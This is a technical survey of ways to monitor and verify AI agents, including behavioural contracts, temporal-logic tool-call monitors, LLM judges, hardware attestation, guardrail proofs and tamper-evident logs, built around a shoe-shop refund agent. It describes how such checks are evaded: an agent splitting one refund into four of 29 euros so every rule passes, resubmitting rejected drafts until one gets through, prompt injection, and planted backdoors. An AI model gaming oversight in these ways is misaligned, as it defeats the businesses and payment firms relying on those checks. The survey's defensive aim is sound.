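Testing a probabilistic rule also takes many sessions. One oversized refund breaks a hard rule, but it doesn't refute a claim that 95 per cent of sessions are free of them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) compares an agent that complies in 95 per cent of sessions with one that complies in 85 per cent. It puts the number of sessions needed to tell them apart at roughly 58 with a test that stops once the evidence is sufficient, and 184 with a fixed sample.

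The main theorem of the first paper is about drift, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of broken rules with how far the agent's mix of actions has moved from a reference session. Bhardwaj assumes that drift D follows a standard random process:

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is the rate at which behaviour drifts by itself, γ is the strength of the correction, and the last term is random noise. Drift and correction balance when α = γD, so the average settles at α/γ. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.10, it settles at 0.2. The mathematics is standard, but the bound depends on the assumption that agents drift in this way. The paper also stresses that expected drift stays below 1 whenever γ is larger than α, but this adds little because the score can't exceed 1 anyway.

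In 12-turn sessions with four models, the process fitted the data moderately well, with R² between 0.49 and 0.75. GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns, then rose to 0.169 by the twelfth. Bhardwaj takes this as confirmation that contracts keep drift bounded, but GPT-5.2's drift was at its highest when the session ended, so it is hard to say that it had settled.

In the largest comparison of models, seven models gave financial advice in 420 sessions, half of them with the contract in the prompt and a monitor running. Agents with the contract complied slightly more with hard rules (an average of 97.3 per cent, against 96.1 per cent without it) but much less with soft rules (82.9 per cent, against 98.2 per cent). Bhardwaj calls this a "transparency effect", meaning that contracts reveal violations which would otherwise go unnoticed. But the same judge model applied the same rules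 to both groups, so violations by agents without a contract should have shown up too. GPT-5.2 averaged 6.07 soft violations in six turns with the contract and none without it, which looks like a single rule failing at every turn. The contract text may have provoked the failure, or the scoring may have treated the two groups differently. Either way, the experiment provides no evidence that contracts improve compliance with soft rules.

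Bhardwaj also built a benchmark of 200 scenarios, in which the software found every violation. Each scenario comes with fields such as "personal data detected: true", so the software only has to read the answer, a limitation that Bhardwaj acknowledges. In real use, another component would have to work out whether an email contains personal data, and its mistakes would carry over into the verdict.

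The first paper estimates the reliability of a chain of agents by multiplying the reliabilities of the agents and the handoffs between them. Five agents at 95 per cent, with four handoffs at 98 per cent, come to about 71 per cent. This assumes that failures are independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested that assumption on pairs of agents, using 18,000 tasks. When both agents ran the same model, 90 per cent of the tasks that at least one agent failed were failed by both. If every agent has to succeed, this overlap means the multiplied figure is too low. The overlap is dangerous when the second agent's job is to catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose the shop uses a second copy of its model to review refunds, and each copy wrongly approves 10 per cent of claims. With the measured overlap, about 9.5 per cent of claims would get past both copies, compared with 1 per cent if the errors were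 independent.

### Contracts for evidence and order

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) deals more with how a company writes and maintains contracts than with proving theorems about them. Song's contract has five parts: the context (including the evidence the agent needs), the input, a class of acceptable outcomes, a procedure for reaching a verdict, and limits on resources such as time, money and tool use. The verdict combines checks by code with grades from a language model, and the agent must pass both. For safety rules, an inconclusive grade counts as a failure.

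The best idea in the paper is to distinguish missing evidence from evidence that something doesn't exist. If the order database times out, the refund agent shouldn't tell the customer that she has no order. Song tested this on a small program that didn't use a language model. The program had to allocate 600 kilowatts across two data centres, one of which had no capacity record. An ordinary version treated the missing record as zero and reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts, while the version written to the contract reported insufficient evidence. The two versions agreed on the other two test cases.

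Song's second example, which uses invented numbers, is an agent that moderates product reviews. A change to its prompt raises the overall score from 91.0 to 93.5 per cent, but the agent now approves reviews containing personal data in 3 of 20 relevant cases. The example shows why a company should set a separate threshold for each important rule. The method is sensible, but nobody has yet measured its effect on a real agent.

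*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) comes closer to what the payment company needs. In its system, ContrAgent, a rule is a formula in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Formulas refer to the agent's tool calls (the requests through which it acts on other systems) and to facts that code can look up, such as the amount of a refund.

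The software turns each formula into a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed set of states. For the rule "no refund before approval, and never more than 42 dollars", the automaton starts in a state called "not approved", and an approval moves it to "approved". A refund before approval, or one above 42 dollars at any time, moves it to "breach", which it never leaves. If the agent has approval and proposes a 50-dollar refund, the monitor blocks the call before it runs and returns a message naming the rule. The same automaton can later check a recorded trace, and it always gives the same result for that trace. Such simple automata are also a natural starting point for a cryptographic proof.

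ContrAgent separates what the agent guarantees from what it assumes about its surroundings. If the service that supplies refund limits sends invalid data, the contract records a failed assumption, not a fault by the agent. A contract that requires the agent to confirm a refund "eventually" stays pending until the session ends. ContrAgent then reminds the agent, and the contract fails if the confirmation still doesn't arrive. The deadline is therefore the end of the session, so an agent that runs around the clock would need a different one.

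Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains. The written policy permits some of these tasks and forbids others.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | None |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 seconds |
| Second model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 seconds |
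| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 seconds |

With a weaker model, rules given in the prompt blocked only 45 per cent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 per cent. SOPBench is a favourable test because its explicit procedures translate well into formulas. Even so, in a replay of recorded runs from 23 models, the contracts caught only about 75 per cent of the unsafe runs. Most of the unsafe runs they missed broke requirements that no contract covered.

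An outside server also needs a contract that the operator can't edit without being noticed. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes AgentBound, a system in which the agent's owner signs each version of the policy, as in TrustTrack. AgentBound also issues signed receipts for its decisions.

### Honesty needs a judge

Code can check part of rule (e), which requires the agent to be honest. If the agent writes "I have refunded 45 euros", a program can look for that refund in the trace. If the agent gives a delivery date, a program can compare it with the order system. But the agent can also mislead a customer without saying anything false, for example by offering her a voucher without mentioning that she is entitled to cash. Catching this requires judging the message as a whole. At thousands of messages a day, another language model or a classifier (a model trained to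 sort texts into categories) will usually do the judging.

The shop could commit to its judge by giving the payment company a hash of the model and its instructions, and later prove that this judge approved every message. The shop then couldn't switch to a more lenient judge after a complaint, and if the shop shared the judge, the payment company could test it on its own examples. But the proof would show only that the judge approved the messages, so it would also cover any message the judge approved by mistake.

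Suppose the agent writes 10,000 messages a day, of which 100 are misleading. The judge rejects 90 per cent of the misleading messages and 5 per cent of the honest ones. That is 585 rejected messages a day, of which 495 are honest. The other ten misleading messages are sent with a valid proof of approval.

Retries make this worse, because an agent that can rewrite and resubmit a rejected message has more chances to get a misleading one through. If each attempt independently has a 10 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 65 per cent. The trace should therefore include the rejected drafts, and the rule should limit their number.

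### The case for symbolic rules

A symbolic rule is one that code decides by fixed logic, without a model's judgement. The shop and the payment company can both run the check and will get the same answer, and a customer can't change the result by arguing. The check is also fast, and in one of Xiao and colleagues' tests, ContrAgent added 0.16 milliseconds per tool call. Symbolic checking also works well with long lists of rules. On SOPBench tasks with ten or more constraints, the agent completed all of the permitted tasks with ContrAgent, but only 18 per cent when the rules were in its prompt, because it refused so often.

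The same paper gives some support to the criticism that symbolic rules miss what matters most. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 47.7 per cent of the time without a defence and 11.1 per cent with contracts written without knowledge of the attacks. A filter that uses a language model to restrict the agent's tools did better, at 6.84 per cent, and the agent completed just as many legitimate tasks, but the filter was slower, at around 500 milliseconds per call. Contracts derived from the attacks reduced the success rate to 0.79 per cent, but the team scored them on the same attacks.

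Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82 per cent involved no malicious tool call. For instance, the agent abandoned its task or included the attacker's text in its reply. In the other 18 per cent, the agent made a harmful call with legitimate-looking values. A contract about tool calls can do little to stop either kind of attack.

ContrAgent achieved an F1 score of 91.8 per cent on R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Human reviewers scored about 89 per cent on the same measure, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. But a system built around a language-model judge scored higher than ContrAgent, and the unsafe records that ContrAgent missed were dangerous because of what their text meant.

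Symbolic checks can also give trivial rules too much weight, making an agent look far more reckless than it is. On another customer-service benchmark, τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 completed between 25 and 60 per cent of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the domain. When Xiao and colleagues also required that it break no rules, the figure fell to zero in every domain. This was mainly because of a rule against sending the user text and making a tool call in the same turn, which Claude broke in at least 97 per cent of its successful runs. Without that rule, the figures were 59, 26 and 19 per cent.

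Symbolic rules are the better choice for payments and data transfers, where a single action can cause harm and the trace contains the relevant facts. Misleading advice and most of rule (e) need a judge, even though judges make errors. A contract that uses both should report the two verdicts separately, because the payment company can read a symbolic rule and decide whether it is good enough, but for a judged rule it also has to decide whether to trust the judge.

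### Keeping the rule and defeating its purpose

Suppose the shop has improved its rules. The agent may connect only to listed hosts and make at most 60 requests in any minute. It must run a policy check before issuing a refund, get a human to review any refund of 30 euros or more, and confirm every refund within 24 hours. Elena wants 116 euros back for boots she has worn for a year. The shop's policy is to refuse such claims, but she tells the agent a long and moving story.

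| Time | What the agent does | Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.00 | Runs the policy check, which returns "refuse" | Check before refunds | Kept |
| 10.01 to 10.04 | Pays Elena 29 euros four times | Review from 30 euros | Kept |
| 10.05 | Emails her to confirm all four refunds | Confirm within 24 hours | Kept |

Elena gets the full 116 euros, and the shop can give the payment company a valid proof that its agent kept every rule. Marín and Chaudhary describe a similar trick in banking. One transfer of 4,800 dollars is normal, but five in a row to the same destination are structuring, which means splitting a sum to stay below a regulatory threshold.

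The policy check failed because the rule required the agent to run it but not to obey the result. A sample formula in the ContrAgent paper, for "refund only after a policy check", has a similar gap. It forbids refunds until a check has run, then allows any number. This is probably harmless when each session covers one task, but if an agent serves customers all day, one check at the start of the day would allow refunds to all of them. ContrAgent's notation can also test the result of a call, so the fault is in the drafting.

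The shop can require a successful check on the same order before each refund, and it can cap the total refunded per order without review. Both are safety properties that code can check, and either would have stopped Elena. But the agent could still send her vouchers, which aren't refunds, and if the rules covered vouchers too, it could give her a 100 per cent discount on her next pair. The shop can close each loophole once someone notices it, but it can't prove that it has found them all. The shop wants the agent to pay only people who are owed money, and code that checks the agent's actions can't determine whether Elena's boots were faulty.

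A limit on total damage is more robust than a longer list of forbidden tricks. Under the rules in the table, the agent could pay out 60 refunds of 29 euros every minute, or about 2.5 million euros a day. If the shop capped what the agent could give away in any form without human approval at 500 euros a day, it could lose no more than that to these tricks. But to check the cap, the payment company would need a complete record of what the agent gave away.

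## Attesting what software is running

Suppose the shoe shop writes its 500-euro daily cap into a small program, the refund checker, and sends every refund through it. The payment company can read the code and agree that it enforces the cap. But it can't see what is actually running on the shop's machine, where someone could delete one line and restart the program. A signed promise from the shop wouldn't help much, because the payment company would still have to take the shop's word.

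In remote attestation, the processor hashes the program it is about to run and signs the hash with a key that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. If the hardware works as intended, the payment company learns which program is running. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about how much that reveals about the program's behaviour.

### How remote attestation works

The refund checker runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor that even the machine's administrator and operating system can't read or alter. Early TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protected single programs. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), which leaves more room for AI software.

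When the checker loads, the hardware hashes its code and configuration. This hash is the measurement, and deleting the line with the cap would change it completely.

The payment server then sends a challenge. As in the PTV protocol, this is a fresh random number that stops the shop from reusing an old report. The hardware puts the measurement and the challenge into a short report and signs it with its attestation key.

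When the report arrives, the server checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the challenge is the one it just sent, and that the measurement matches an expected value. The payment company can work out the expected value by building the checker from source, provided the same source always produces the same file. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a successful check is evidence that the remote system started with the approved software in a genuine TEE. The check covers the software at launch but not data that arrives afterwards.

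The shop could still cheat by running the honest checker to answer challenges while another program sends the refunds. Haldar, Chandra and Franz warned about this switch in *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004). One remedy is that the checker creates a key pair inside the TEE and the hardware includes the public key in the signed report. The payment server then accepts only refunds signed with the matching private key.

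The checker also depends on the software beneath it. On an ordinary computer, a hardware module measures the start-up software, which measures the next layer, and so on up to the application, so a layer doesn't normally have to attest to its own integrity. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the IETF's overview of the subject, describes this as layered attestation. The architecture also lets a separate verifier compare the measurements with expected values and send the server only the result. The server then doesn't have to maintain its own list of expected values, but it must also trust the verifier.

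Attestation shows that a system is in a good state "for some value of 'good'", according to the document. Someone still has to decide which programs belong on the list of approved programs.

### From code to properties

Haldar and colleagues thought that attestation certified the wrong thing, because a program's hash identifies the program but doesn't show how it will behave. Even an approved program can have bugs. Lists of approved hashes are also hard to maintain, since a program with 20 optional patches has more than a million possible versions, each with its own hash. A server that approves only a few of them will reject people who have just installed a security fix.

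An alternative, semantic remote attestation, uses a virtual machine of the kind that runs Java programs. Ordinary hashes and signatures establish that the virtual machine is genuine. The virtual machine then analyses or monitors the program running inside it and reports the results.

In a prototype based on the file-sharing network Gnutella, the server sent a small "protocol watcher" to each client's virtual machine. The watcher checked that the client announced its own network address and offered only files it had, because attackers could use false announcements to flood a victim with traffic. Sending 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the watcher. The team had no trusted hardware, so its chain of signatures began with the operating system, which a dishonest owner could have replaced. But the design was already a form of behavioural attestation, because the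 hash identified the watcher, which reported on a program that could change.

In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, published the same year, Sadeghi and Stüble feared that attestation would harm competition because film or music companies would accept only a few mainstream configurations and shut out Linux users. They wanted a computer to prove it had a property, such as keeping programs strictly separate, without revealing what software it ran.

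A computer can prove that its configuration S has a property P without revealing S. First, a trusted third party evaluates S and signs a certificate stating that it has P. In one version, the computer's security chip receives the certificate and a fresh challenge, checks that its own measurement equals S, and signs a statement containing P and the challenge but not S. Another version works with existing chips and uses a zero-knowledge proof that the computer's configuration has a valid certificate.

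The third party must now work out which properties a configuration enforces, which Sadeghi and Stüble concede is "difficult, if not impossible" in practice. When someone discovers a bug, certificates that depended on its absence become false and need to be revoked. Short certificate lifetimes would help, but Sadeghi and Stüble call this solution unsatisfying.

A similar idea has returned for agents whose code is secret. The payment company can learn nothing useful from the hash of a secret program alone. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests that an auditor examine the code and attach its findings to the hash, so that anyone who later receives the hash can rely on the audit. The auditor could be a language model in a TEE, which would let the shop keep its code private. However, comments written into the code to mislead the model could easily fool it.

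Other researchers extended attestation to the state of running programs. *Attestation is All You Need* traces this history, then proposes attesting agents' actions.

### A token format for agents

Companies need a common format to exchange this evidence. The IETF published a general one in April 2025, *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*. An EAT is a signed list of fields that describe a system's hardware and software, but none of the fields are specific to AI.

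*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) proposes a set of claims about an agent, including hashes of the model's weights and of the policy on its inputs, an identifier for the training data, the addresses the agent may call, and how long it keeps data. A token for the machine can contain one for the agent, which can contain one for each model. The layer below the agent reports the model's hash, so the agent doesn't report on itself.

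These fields deserve different amounts of trust. Hardware can measure a file of weights as it loads, but not which data trained the model or whether the shop will delete a customer's messages after the session. For those fields, the signature shows only who made the claim. Many agents also use a model that runs on another company's servers, so the operator has no weights to hash. In that case, the draft relies on a model identifier that the verifier can match against an endorsement from the provider.

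The profile is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal rather than a standard. This version expired on 27 August 2026, and its security section contains only a heading. *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, an earlier draft on attesting what agents can do, has also expired. *AEP over RATS* (2026) is an individual sketch from June that would tie the record of an agent's action to hardware evidence about the machine. It includes a question for the IETF's working group about whether existing mechanisms already cover this. The underlying Entity Attestation Token is on the standards track, but its AI extensions are not.

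### Certificates that lapse when the tools change

An agent can gain new powers while its program stays the same. Many agents find tools as they run, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that is certified to write and test code, then adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace, and still has valid credentials. The shop's refund agent could acquire a voucher tool in the same way.

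Zhou's solution is a capability-bound certificate. It names the agent's model and contains a hash of its tool list:

H = SHA-256(tool list)

Each entry in the list gives a tool's name, version and permissions, along with a hash of its code. The verifier grants access at time t only if the hash of the current list, H(t), equals the hash H in the certificate. Adding the voucher tool changes the hash, so the certificate stops working until a person or organisation authorises the new list. Verification takes about 97 microseconds. A version that hides the agent's tools from the server takes 13.8 milliseconds.

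Zhou leaves memory and conversation out of the hash because otherwise every message would void the certificate. This is sensible, but it means Maria's agent would have kept its certificate after the prompt injection, because its tools hadn't changed.

For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the public description, so the supplier can change the code without affecting the certificate. The scheme also needs an honest report of the current tool list. In the version that hides the tools, the agent computes H(t) itself, so a compromised agent might use the old list. A TEE could prevent this by running trusted code that compiles the list. Zhou adds that a TEE alone isn't enough, because an attested agent can still acquire new tools. To verify the model, Zhou would use a TEE or replay checks. Replay checks suit some models better than others and only limit how often a substitute model could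 behave differently.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) also covers the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. Just before an agent runs, its software compares the model, tools and prompt hash with the approved values, and any mismatch stops the run. So far this has only been simulated, and the checks are unsigned. ATI doesn't repeat the check on agents that receive the request later, so a specialist agent at another firm could differ from its approved version without anyone noticing.

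### Proving that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is a separate check on what an agent receives, does or writes, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous messages. An operator can advertise a guardrail without running it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets a user verify that a particular open-source guardrail ran, while the operator keeps the agent's design private.

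The guardrail is part of a wrapper program, f. The hardware measures f as it loads, and the operator then loads the private agent into it. The wrapper provides the agent's only connection to a language model, so it can apply the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and replies. For a message x and a reply r, it computes

d = Hash(x, r)

and the hardware signs d together with the measurement of f. The user calculates the expected measurement from the public code, hashes the message and reply, and checks the signature. If everything matches, this wrapper produced this reply to this message, with its guardrail in place.

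The team tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act for its owner in chat apps, using GPT-5.1 as the model and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as the TEE. Changing a line of the guardrail's code produced a different measurement in all 10 trials. Changing a random byte of the signed report invalidated the signature in all 100 trials, and altering the reply caused a hash mismatch in all 100. These tests show that the hashing and signing work properly, but they don't cover attempts to fool the guardrail or get around it from inside the TEE.

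Running in the TEE made each step 25 to 38 per cent slower:

| Step | Ordinary server | TEE | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Writing replies in the safety test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Fact check with Loki | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Writing replies in the fact-checking test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

Producing the signed report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server, but less than five dollars a day.

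Jin and colleagues insist that nobody should advertise the result as a proof of safety, partly because guardrails make mistakes. Llama Guard 3 caught 54 per cent of unsafe examples, and 59 per cent of the examples it flagged were unsafe, giving an F1 score of 0.56. The 46 per cent of unsafe examples it missed would have passed with a valid proof that the guardrail had run.

Another reason is that the guardrail has to be public, so a dishonest operator can test wording on a copy until some gets through. In the paper's example, a financial news agent attaches a valid proof to false advice that its operator has tuned to pass the guardrail.

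The agent also runs inside the TEE but is not included in the measurement. If the wrapper has a flaw, the agent might run commands that bypass the guardrail. The paper suggests letting operators load only prompts, not executable code. That restriction would suit a chatbot better than an agent whose job includes writing and running programs.

Another weakness of the experiment was that Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so the measurement covered the wrapper that called it but not the classifier itself. The wrapper can confirm that it has reached the genuine service, but users have to trust the service to run the right model. The shop's refund checker wouldn't have this problem, because the whole rule fits inside the measured program.

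In a demonstration on the messaging app Telegram, users could ask the agent for proof of a reply. This version hashed the reply without the question, so a proof for "Yes, that's safe" would not show what the user had asked about.

### Attesting a test result

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) uses TEEs to prove how well a model did on a test. The model's owner wants to keep the weights secret, and the auditor wants to hide the questions so the owner can't prepare the model for them. Both send encrypted files to a TEE, which runs the test. The hardware then signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and the statement goes into a public log.

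When a user later sends a prompt, a TEE loads the model and checks its hash against the audited model's hash. The reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the score.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On one of them, it produced toxic output in 2.4 per cent of cases. The TEE couldn't use a graphics processor (GPU), so the model generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and each token cost about 48 times as much. The paper's abstract gives 21.7 times, but its detailed figures show that this compares a GPU with an ordinary processor outside a TEE. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in TEE support to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

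An attested audit covers a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, while a guardrail proof covers one reply. A customer who knows that the model's toxicity rate is 2.4 per cent still can't tell whether the message in front of her is toxic. Any change to the model also requires a new audit, whereas the shop could keep the same guardrail and change its agent freely.

The audited model may differ from the one the company serves. The team stored the model's weights at lower precision to fit it into the TEE, and the protocol lets a company serve the full model based on an audit of the compressed one. The full model scored 58.9 per cent on a test of general knowledge and the compressed one scored 51.4 per cent, so the approximation is fairly rough.

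### Trusting the chip maker

Both prototypes depend on Amazon, which runs the machines and signs the reports. With other TEEs, the signature leads back to a chip maker such as Intel or AMD. Anyone relying on a report must trust the company behind it to design hardware that measures programs correctly, guard its root keys, certify only genuine chips, and fix flaws in the low-level software beneath the TEE. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which result to believe. But each extra TEE is another place where the weights and questions could leak.

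Physical attacks are a more pressing problem. SC Media reports that researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix used an attack called TEE.Fail to extract keys from Intel and AMD TEEs on fully patched systems, and that neither company plans a fix. Someone with an attestation key can sign a report for any program, including one that isn't running in a TEE.

These attacks require access to the machine, so they are less of a concern for a company that rents a cloud server and worries about remote hackers. The payment company is more exposed, because the party it wants evidence about may own the machine. A shop that keeps the server in its back office has both the access and a motive. The payment company would be safer insisting that the agent run in the data centre of a cloud provider with no interest in the shop's refunds. It would also need separate evidence of the machine's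 location, since an attestation report doesn't normally show it.

### The same program on different inputs

Suppose the hardware is sound and the shop attests its entire agent. The agent program is probably a fairly simple loop that sends text to a model and carries out the tool calls that come back. Much of the agent's behaviour depends on that text and on the model, and a measurement at launch covers only part of the text and part of the model.

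| What affects behaviour | What the launch measurement can cover | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | All of it | Little, unless the program can edit it |
| Customers' messages | Nothing | Any customer can try to persuade or trick the agent |
| Memory | Its starting contents | It changes with each conversation |
| Tool outputs | Nothing | A web page or invoice can contain hidden instructions |
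| Model inside the TEE | Its weights | Its random choices when writing |
| Model on an outside service | The code that calls it | The provider can replace or alter the model |

Measurements of Maria's agent at 9.00 and 9.20 would have been identical. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a TEE faithfully runs whatever code it is given and can't verify that the agent's intent was legitimate.

Some systems remove part of the variation. For example, Schnabl and colleagues start every user session with blank memory. That works for answering questions, but an agent handling a week-long refund dispute has to reload its notes on what the customer said earlier, which brings the variation back.

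Fixed weights don't guarantee good behaviour either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

Attesting more often would reveal a replaced program sooner. In *Composable Attestation*, Sun and Evans (2026) propose a way to update the evidence when one component changes without measuring all the others again. They have not built it. It could reduce the work of frequent checks, but those checks would still cover only the components, not what the agent did with them.

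The inference works much better for the refund checker. It adds up the day's refunds and refuses any that would take the total above 500 euros, and nothing a customer says can change the sum.

### Attesting the checker instead of the agent

Confidential MCP applies this idea to tool calls in general. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes an open-source version called cMCP. The agent sends its tool calls to a gateway in a TEE. The gateway checks each call against a written policy and allows it, blocks it or removes part of it. The hardware attestation includes a hash of the policy, so an outsider can confirm that the agreed rules were in force. The gateway then issues a signed record of which tools the agent called and what the gateway decided under the policy.

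As with the shop's firewall, the evidence would still hold if the shop changed its model. The cap on refunds would too, even if the agent believed every story customers told it. The gateway is similar to Haldar and colleagues' protocol watcher, except that it can also block a call.

cMCP is still a developer preview. Its verification software has passed tests on genuine reports from AMD and Intel hardware. It can also run without a TEE, but then the record is only as reliable as the operator. By default, it signs one record per session, so a server that wants evidence for each call has to ask the operator to configure it that way.

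Siddique argues for the design but acknowledges its limits. Attestation can't show that the policy is good, and the record doesn't yet cover what happens inside the tool. The record could show that the gateway allowed a 29-euro refund, but not that the refund tool paid out 29 euros.

Like the firewall, the gateway covers only the traffic that goes through it. Jin and colleagues deal with this by isolating the TEE from the network and sending its traffic through their own software. The shop could do the same, but it could also run a second agent on another machine. The payment server would reject that agent's refunds because they lacked the right key, but it would have no record of the vouchers.

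## Keeping a complete and unaltered record

When a customer complains in June about a refund from March, the payment company has to rely on a record that the shop has had three months to edit. The record may also have been incomplete from the start, because the agent issued a voucher through a route that wasn't logged or someone switched the logging off for an hour. Cryptographers have had good defences against editing for decades, but gaps are much harder to detect, and some of the formats proposed for agents' records can't provide all the protection claimed for them.

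### Three refunds in a chain

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Changing an early entry therefore changes every later hash. A toy hash function can illustrate this. It starts from 5 and, for each refund, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the refund in euros and keeps the last two digits. A refund of 29 euros gives 7 × 5 + 29 = 64. The next refund, of 45 euros, gives 7 × 64 + 45 = 493, so its hash is 93. A third, of 20 euros, gives 7 × 93 + 20 = 671, so its hash is 71.

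Later, someone at the shop changes the second refund to 15 euros:

| Entry | Original refund | Original hash | Edited refund | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 64 | 29 | 64 |
| 2 | 45 | 93 | 15 | 63 |
| 3 | 20 | 71 | 20 | 61 |

If he leaves the stored hashes alone, the check fails at entry 2, where the sum now gives 63 but the log still contains 93. If he corrects that hash, the check fails at entry 3. He can also recompute the chain to the end. The log is then consistent again, but it ends in 61, and the payment company can catch him only if it noted the 71 beforehand. (With the toy function, he could get back to 71 by also changing the last refund to 30 euros. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to do this.)

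A chain therefore protects entries only up to the last hash that someone outside the shop has kept. Signing the entries doesn't help if the shop has the key. In *Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents*, Dembowski (2026) describes signed, chained receipts for an agent's actions, and acknowledges that anyone with the key and write access can replace the whole history. Proposed remedies include publishing a hash to an outside log after each session, and having a separate service co-sign every receipt so that a forger needs both keys.

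Some older logging schemes change the signing key after each entry and destroy the old one. A hacker who breaks in at noon can't re-sign the morning's entries, but a dishonest operator who kept copies of the old keys could.

### Merkle trees

Proving that one entry belongs to a long chain takes a lot of data. For the first refund in a log of 1,048,576 entries, the shop would have to supply a hash for every later entry, about 34 megabytes. A Merkle tree reduces the proof to 640 bytes.

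The shop hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing until a single hash, the root, is left. Suppose the log has eight entries and the payment company has the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the shop sends the entry and three hashes:

1. the hash of entry 4
2. the joint hash of entries 1 and 2
3. the joint hash of entries 5 to 8

To check an inclusion proof for entry 3, the company hashes the entry, combines the result with each hash in the proof in turn, and should arrive at the root. Each extra hash doubles the number of entries a proof can cover, so a proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

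A consistency proof shows that a later version of a log begins with the earlier version, unchanged. If the log had four entries on Monday, when the company saved its root, and has eight on Tuesday, Monday's root should be the hash of the left half of Tuesday's tree. The shop sends the joint hash of entries 5 to 8, and the company combines it with Monday's root. The result should match Tuesday's root, but it won't if the shop has altered one of Monday's refunds. Logs of other sizes need a few more hashes.

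In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) built a tamper-evident log for settings where nobody trusts the logger. Clients submit events, and auditors repeatedly challenge the logger to prove that those events are still there and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. The prototype handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits a second.

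The guarantee covers only events from before the logger turned dishonest. Nobody knows when that will happen, so auditors have to keep checking. Crosby and Wallach also assume that the clients are honest. This is awkward for the payment company, because the client submitting events is the shop's own agent.

### Catching a shop with two histories

A dishonest shop could also keep two logs. It gives the payment company the root of a log with 800 refunds and its tax adviser the root of one with 650. The shop only ever adds entries to each log, so it can produce valid consistency proofs for both. The company and the adviser can detect the deception only by comparing roots.

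One solution is to publish the root where everyone will see the same copy. Starting in 1995, the timestamping company Surety published a weekly hash in the classified ads of the *New York Times*.

Certificate Transparency keeps public logs of the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Google engineers developed it after hackers obtained false certificates for Google's websites in 2011. Issuers submit their certificates to the logs, which are built as Merkle trees, and each log's owner signs its roots. Domain owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. Independent witnesses collect the signed roots and compare them. Two different signed roots for the same log at the same size prove that the owner has shown different histories to different people, and anyone can check that proof.

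Certificate Transparency also discourages gaps in the record. The main browsers reject a certificate that lacks a log operator's signed promise to include it, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to an attacker. The payment company could copy this by refusing any refund without evidence that an independent log has accepted it. This works because the payment company wants the evidence, whereas whoever received the bank details from Maria's agent would never have asked for any.

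PeerReview, which Andreas Haeberlen, Petr Kouznetsov and Peter Druschel presented in 2007, extends the idea to everything the computers in a network send each other. Each computer logs its messages in a hash chain. Every message it sends includes a signed hash of its log so far, and the recipient must return an acknowledgement with a signed hash of its own log. Recipients pass the hashes they receive to witnesses assigned to the sender. The witnesses fetch the sender's log and check that all the hashes belong to a single chain. If the sender left a message out, its log won't match the hash that the recipient passed on.

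The witnesses also rerun the sender's software on the logged inputs and compare the results. This comparison is harder with a language model that gives different answers to the same input. PeerReview eventually exposes any misbehaviour that affects an honest computer, and never convicts an honest one. But two dishonest computers can exchange messages that neither logs without any witness finding out.

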